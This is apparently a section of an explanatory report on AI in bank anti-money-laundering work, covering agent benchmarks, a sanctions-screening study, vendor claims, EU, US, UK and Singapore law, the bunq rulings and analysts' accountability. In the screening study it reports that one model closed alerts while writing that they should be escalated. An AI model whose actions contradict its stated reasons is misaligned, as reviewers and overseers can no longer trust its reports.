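Newer systems investigate cases as well as summarising them. The agent in *AMLBench* (2026), for example, traces funds across blockchains, starting with a few clues and a time window. A language model chooses a query, reads the result and decides what to look up next, until it submits the transfers it considers relevant. An analyst reviewing such a case has to judge the search as well as the conclusion, because the agent may have stopped before it reached the important payment.

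Banks already use AI agents to investigate alerts. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, Crosman (2026) reports that the Omaha bank says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. Whether this improves investigations depends on how often the agents are wrong.

The newest public test suggests that AI assistants are wrong fairly often. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that Bretton gave 14 AI models 79 first-line money-laundering investigations. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write an accurate record that a bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time. On cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

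Across all models, 65% of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28% of attempts both matched and had an adequate record, so more than half of the matching decisions were inadequately documented. An analyst who accepts one of these recommendations makes the right decision but files inadequate reasons for it, which helps accuracy and harms accountability. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than mistakes about the data. The models had often identified the warning signs but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, so an analyst who checked only the listed facts would miss the error.

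Eight of the models missed cases that needed escalation more often than they escalated harmless ones. Missed cases are the worse error for a bank, since an analyst may never look at a case again after an agent has closed it. All the models failed the same 24 cases. Some of these were probably hard, but in others the analysts' answer may have been debatable.

Bretton sells AI services to banks, and low scores for general-purpose models help it argue that banks need a specialist. Cove Labs, whose business is evaluating AI models, found a similar weakness when it tested four AI providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got one in three risk ratings wrong (O’Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*).

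Agents can also give different answers when they investigate the same case twice. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) tests agents that search for negative news about businesses, and one of its measures is reliability across repeated runs. A bank needs to know how consistent its agent's answers are before it promises that it can reproduce a decision.

### A test with known answers

The most careful of these tests covers sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers' names with official lists of people under sanctions. Screening is a different task from transaction monitoring, but it also produces mostly false alerts that a first reviewer has to close, and researchers can construct test cases with known correct answers. Huyut (2026) notes in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* that earlier studies of language models in production used banks' private data, which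 outsiders cannot check.

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictional customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British or EU sanctions lists. Their names appeared as a Turkish bank might record them, and some of their dates of birth contained a small error. Software raised an alert for each close match. Three language models followed a short written policy to close or escalate each alert and give a reason. Huyut registered the hypotheses in advance and compared the models with a fixed rule that closed an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

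The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second reviewer. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9, or 31% to 98% fewer, but they closed the alerts on 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people. This met the safety standard Huyut had set beforehand, which allowed the models to miss at most 2 percentage points more than the rule did.

Huyut then found a mistake in the data. For 21 listed people, the altered date of birth conflicted with the real one under the policy, so the rule had correctly closed their alerts. Without them, the rule missed nobody and no model met the standard. Errors in the data for fewer than 2% of the listed people had reversed the conclusion about safety. A bank's records of who is guilty contain far more errors than that, and the bank cannot find them all.

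The models' reasons were mostly accurate. They described the match between dates of birth correctly in over 98% of alerts. Yet one model closed some alerts despite writing that they should be escalated. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the reason with the decision, but only if the bank has someone read the closed alerts.

Most of the missed people were lost during name matching, before the language models reviewed any alerts. The name-matching software raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while the language models wrongly closed alerts on 17 to 25. The software found only 69% of Arabic names in Turkish spelling. Explanations shown beside alerts cannot help reviewers catch people who never trigger an alert.

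### Three questions for a vendor's figures

Vendors rarely publish this much detail. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication and the AMLA Standard* advertises 70% fewer false positives "in live deployments" and alerts resolved in under two minutes, down from about 20 hours.

The vendor's figure of twenty hours is close to the Bank Policy Institute's average for a full suspicious activity report, but most alerts take far less time. A bank whose analysts spend an hour on each alert would save much less than the advertisement implies. To credit its explanations for any savings, the vendor would also need a comparison in which analysts saw the same alerts and scores without the explanations.

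A fall in false alerts is not enough to judge a system, because closing 70% of all alerts at random would remove about 70% of the false ones and 70% of the real ones. The buyer needs the number of criminals caught and an estimate of the number missed, for the same amount of work. Bretton tells customers that an update leaves "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically". This means its software had wrongly cleared some alerts, and the buyer should ask how many, before and after the update.

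Vendors' results can be biased because vendors choose which customers to report on, and because the analysts who confirm alerts may have read the vendor's explanation first. The most convincing figures come from an outsider who knows the right answers and hides them from the analysts. For instance, an auditor could plant 200 realistic laundering cases in the queue and report that analysts who saw only the score wrongly closed 60, while those who also saw the explanation wrongly closed 40.

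## What laws, supervisors and case records say about explanation and responsibility

The law largely determines what a bank keeps on file about its alerts, which is all an auditor or supervisor can judge when inspecting them. It also largely determines which decisions customers hear about, and they can challenge only those. In the European Union, the main rules change on 10 July 2027, when the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation starts to apply.

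### Automated decisions under the EU's money-laundering rules

The regulation, which the EU publishes on its law site EUR-Lex, allows banks to make decisions with AI. Article 76(5) sets the conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who its customers are and how they use their accounts.
- A person must intervene meaningfully in certain decisions to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to tighten or relax the checks on a customer.
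- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

Article 76 does not define "meaningful", though an employee who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation would presumably not meet the requirement. People in the meal experiment often followed wrong advice, so having a person in the process does not show that anyone checked the result.

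The list of decisions that require a person to intervene does not include closing an alert or holding back a payment by an existing customer. A person has to intervene if a model moves the building firm into a higher risk category and the bank then demands more documents, but software could apparently go on closing low-scoring alerts by itself. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. That right is little help here, because a wrongly closed alert harms the victims of the crime, not the customer.

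The duty to keep records is broader. Under Article 77, a bank must record each assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the information it considered and the result, whether or not it files a report. If an automatic closure counts as an assessment, which seems likely, a score alone would hardly be an adequate record.

A score alone is also not enough for a report, because Article 69 requires banks to base a suspicion on circumstances such as the customer's characteristics, the pattern of transactions or the origin of the money. A compliance officer sends the report. Article 72 protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting in good faith, even if no crime took place. It does not protect an analyst who wrongly closes an alert, so someone worried about blame has a reason to report doubtful cases.

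### The AI Act mostly leaves these systems out

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose.

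Money-laundering monitoring does not qualify for that exception, because the Commission does not regard it as detecting financial fraud. It is still not high-risk, because it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. A system that a bank designed both to detect laundering and to help set credit scores could be high-risk.

The Act's human-oversight duty for high-risk systems therefore does not apply to ordinary transaction monitoring. Article 86, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), does not apply either. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the decision is based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Bank customers will get a comparable right under the money-laundering regulation.

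Under the draft guidelines, an AI system that a public authority uses to flag benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision, because the flag itself can bring scrutiny and delay. A bank's alert can do the same to a customer, but the guidelines treat it differently because of the wording of Annex III, not because bank alerts were found to be harmless.

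The classification could still change. The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

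### The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore

US regulators loosened their approach to model risk in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance relies more on broad principles, according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. The guidance states that regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

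The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only as one option for testing whether a model is sound. It also excludes simple rules and generative AI. If a bank uses fixed rules to raise alerts, a random forest to score them and a language model to write the summaries, the guidance covers only the random forest. Under the guidance, banks should choose suitable controls for the excluded parts themselves.

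The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of AI. By June, regulators were privately questioning banks about it but not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

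The UK puts more weight on named individuals. Under its senior managers regime, each important area of a bank has a senior manager who is responsible for it. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise that manager only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An explanation beside an alert would be weak evidence of reasonable steps. Test results, staffing decisions and the manager's response to warnings would be stronger evidence.

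UK supervisors published principles for managing model risk in 2023. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations* that, under these principles, banks should tell a model's users about its merits and limitations, and poor explainability counts as one sign that a model is complex.

Singapore's principles give more attention to the customer. Firms that use AI should give customers a way to ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review. The country's central bank has also acknowledged that few established methods exist for explaining what generative AI produces. This applies directly to the language-model summaries OCBC shows its analysts.

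### Can common explanation methods meet the standard?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors but does not set rules. The views in it are their own. They accept that complex models may fail existing requirements and that using SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals to explain them may not fix this. Technical tests have also found most of the weaknesses they list, such as inaccuracy and instability. They add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

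According to the paper, the current rules set the strictest explanation requirements for the models that are hardest to explain. A model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, including for explanation.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes allow a model that falls slightly short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the bank would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output, strengthen human oversight and be ready to switch it off.

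This compromise is reasonable when a bank can measure its model's results. But a bank cannot count the money launderers it misses, so it would struggle to prove that its complex model is unambiguously better.

Human oversight also does not fully replace an explanation. If nobody can work out why a model gave a low score, the analyst overseeing it is unlikely to notice that the reason was bad. The analyst can still investigate the customer independently, but that takes time, which banks often buy these models to save.

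### What each audience may see

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want explanations to suit their audience, which is not part of most existing requirements. Anti-money-laundering law also restricts who may receive an explanation. Article 73 of the EU regulation forbids a bank and its staff from telling a customer that they have reported, or will report, that customer. A launderer who was warned could move the money or destroy evidence.

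The ban also covers disclosing that the bank is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, so it applies even if an analyst closes the alert. The bank may still inform supervisors and, under certain conditions, other companies in its group or another bank involved in the same transaction.

| Audience | Main question | What they may see | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this activity suspicious? | The alert, the customer's file, and any score and reasons the bank chooses to show | The bank may hide the score to reduce bias |
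| Internal auditor | Do staff and software follow the bank's rules? | Case files, including closed alerts, and test results | Auditors should not review their own decisions |
| Supervisor | Does the bank control its system and obey the law? | The same records, plus who approved the system and its settings | The ban on disclosure does not apply |
| Customer | Why did the bank refuse me or close my account? | An explanation of that decision and a way to challenge it | Nothing that reveals a report or an assessment |

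Auditors and supervisors need information about many cases. The Federal Reserve describes internal audit's job as judging whether the bank's model controls are rigorous, rather than repeating the technical tests. To make that judgment, an auditor would learn more from 200 closed alerts and the bank's error rates than from one attribution chart.

The customer is in the hardest position. If the bank reports the building firm and later closes its account, Article 76 allows the firm to ask why. The bank could say that the firm did not provide documents for the loan, which the firm already knows because the bank asked for them, but not that a model had flagged the five transfers as possible laundering. The explanation would be true but incomplete, and the firm could not challenge the flag because it would not have been told about it.

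It is also unclear how far the exception for reports extends. The article excludes explanations "in relation to a report", which could mean only the report itself or also an account closure that follows from it. A bank that reads the exception broadly could refuse to explain many closures. Under either reading, the bank cannot send the customer a copy of the analyst's screen, because even the heading "money-laundering risk score" would reveal too much.

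Card fraud is usually simpler because the cardholder is normally the victim, so the bank can ask them whether they made a payment. If the bank suspects the customer of being a money mule, the ban on disclosure applies again.

### The bunq ruling

The Dutch online bank bunq has gone to court over these responsibilities. It used AI to check customers and monitor transactions, and DNB, the central bank, considered the results inadequate. According to DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V*, DNB ordered bunq in July 2019 to change its practices and rejected the bank's objection in February 2020. A Rotterdam court then annulled part of that decision, and both sides appealed.

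On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled that DNB had not proved bunq's AI-based method unlawful. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* reports that bunq had explained how the method worked and why it reduced the risk of laundering. The tribunal also found that DNB had not shown why bunq needed to ask existing business customers more about the purpose of their accounts. DNB's complaint about the monitoring of those customers depended on that point, so it failed too.

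bunq (2022) called the ruling a landmark victory for modern technology. The outcome was more mixed. In DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the central bank stressed that the tribunal had upheld other breaches. bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from or who ultimately owned some companies, and it had fallen short in its extra checks on politically exposed persons, such as senior officials.

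Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* shows that the method the tribunal accepted was mainly a way of establishing what customers intended to use their accounts for. The ruling therefore does not approve any particular model for scoring alerts. bunq's explanation probably helped, but it described the whole method to a court, not the reasons shown on an analyst's screen. It also helped bunq that DNB had to prove the method broke the law.

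### When someone has to answer for the alerts

A later dispute between the same parties concerned individual customer files. DNB fined bunq for insufficient customer due diligence, and bunq objected. According to the contents list of DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V* (2025), DNB accused bunq of doing too little to investigate its system's alerts about one customer and of missing several of that customer's striking transactions.

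DNB rejected bunq's objection to the fine on 14 October 2025, and bunq appealed to the court on 24 November. The fine was therefore not final when DNB last updated *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* in December 2025.

One complaint is that the bank did too little after the system raised an alert. A clear explanation might have led an analyst to the right evidence, but someone would still have had to investigate. The other is that the system missed a transaction, which left no alert to explain. DNB held the bank responsible in both cases.

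In 2020, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce, partly to match the number of staff available to review them. FinCEN penalised an executive who could have changed this, not the analysts who reviewed the remaining alerts. The important evidence concerned the cap and the warnings from staff, and no explanation of an individual alert would have contained it.

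A Hamburg case concerned explanations more directly, although it did not involve alerts. The city's data protection authority fined a company €492,000 for failing to give customers adequate reasons when they asked why it had automatically rejected them, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025). The customers had a right to an explanation, so failing to provide one was itself a breach.

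So far, authorities have asked whether the bank investigated, whether its controls were adequate and whether it answered its customers. None of these cases depended on whether a feature attribution was accurate, but that may change as more banks rely on models.

### The moral crumple zone

Explanations should make it easier to hold people to account, because a later reader can see what information the analyst had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how this can go wrong. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

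An explanation could put an analyst in that position. Suppose the building firm's alert arrives with a low score and the reason "long-standing customer with stable income". The analyst confirms that the firm has been a customer for 12 years and closes the alert. Police later discover that the loan was criminal money. The file contains the analyst's name, the decision and a sensible reason, but it does not show that the model had no data on the payer or that the analyst had no way to find this out.

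The explanation made the analyst look better informed without making them better able to check the score. The analyst can no longer point out that the system gave no reasons, because the bank can reply that the reasons were on the screen.

Workload makes this worse. An analyst who must review 40 alerts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the analyst can properly check only 24 of the 40. Only the analyst's name appears on the case, even though a manager set the workload.

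The penalties in the public cases fell on firms and one senior executive, so there is little sign that supervisors blame analysts. But supervisors deal mainly with firms and their managers, and banks seldom publish their reasons for disciplining or dismissing an analyst. Banks could therefore be blaming analysts in the way that concerns Elish, without any enforcement record showing it.

In the car-price experiment, people who found the AI more transparent also tended to assign it more responsibility for the outcome. An explanation might therefore make an analyst feel less responsible, even as the bank's file makes them look more responsible.

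The objection limits what an analyst can fairly answer for, though it does not show that explanations are useless for accountability. The analyst can check whether the five transfers arrived and whether the firm produced a loan contract. The model team should answer for whether the attribution is faithful, and management for whether there was enough time to investigate. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says that people need expertise, independence and enough influence to get a model changed if they are to challenge it effectively. An analyst working through a queue usually lacks at least the influence.

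### Records that would settle who was responsible

A bank can divide responsibility in this way only if its records show what each person knew and controlled. Article 77 requires the information considered and the result, but it does not mention model versions or attributions. These records would fill most of the gap:

| Record | What an outsider could establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, alert threshold and who approved them | Which system produced the score, and who answers for its settings | A vendor may change its model without giving details |
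| Score and explanation exactly as shown | What the analyst was told | Does not show that the explanation was faithful |
| Evidence the analyst opened, and the time available | Whether the analyst looked at the loan payments and had time to investigate | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Each agreement or override, with reasons | Whether the analyst exercised judgement | Staff may paste in standard text |
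| Later checks and outcomes | Whether the decision was sound | Often unknown in money-laundering cases |

When a language model writes a summary, the bank should also keep the instructions and documents the model received. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a fact missing from the summary was absent from those documents or the model left it out.

The bank needs to save the explanation itself, not just the means to recalculate it, because retraining a model can change its explanations. The EU regulation requires banks to keep these records for five years after the customer relationship ends. If an analyst closes an alert in 2028 and the customer leaves in 2040, the bank must keep the record until 2045, by which time it will probably have replaced the model. The regulation lets banks store a reference instead of a copy, but only if nobody can alter the information. A link to a dashboard that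 recalculates its charts would probably not qualify.

Override records can show that analysts' review is a weak safeguard even when every override was correct. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations and a careful check of a sample suggests that about 100 are wrong. If analysts overrode only 50, they must have accepted at least about 50 wrong ones. The bank should then find out whether they lacked time, evidence or the confidence to disagree, which it would not learn by disciplining the analysts who accepted them.

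An analyst's reasons for a decision are useful only if they are specific. "Activity in line with profile" could appear on almost any closed alert, whereas "Five transfers described as a loan; contract received and payer identified" refers to facts that someone else can look up. Banks should ask for specific reasons whether analysts agree or disagree with the software. A bank can test its records by giving finished cases to a colleague who didn't work on them and asking why the analyst reached each decision. A record is inadequate if the colleague can only repeat the software's score.
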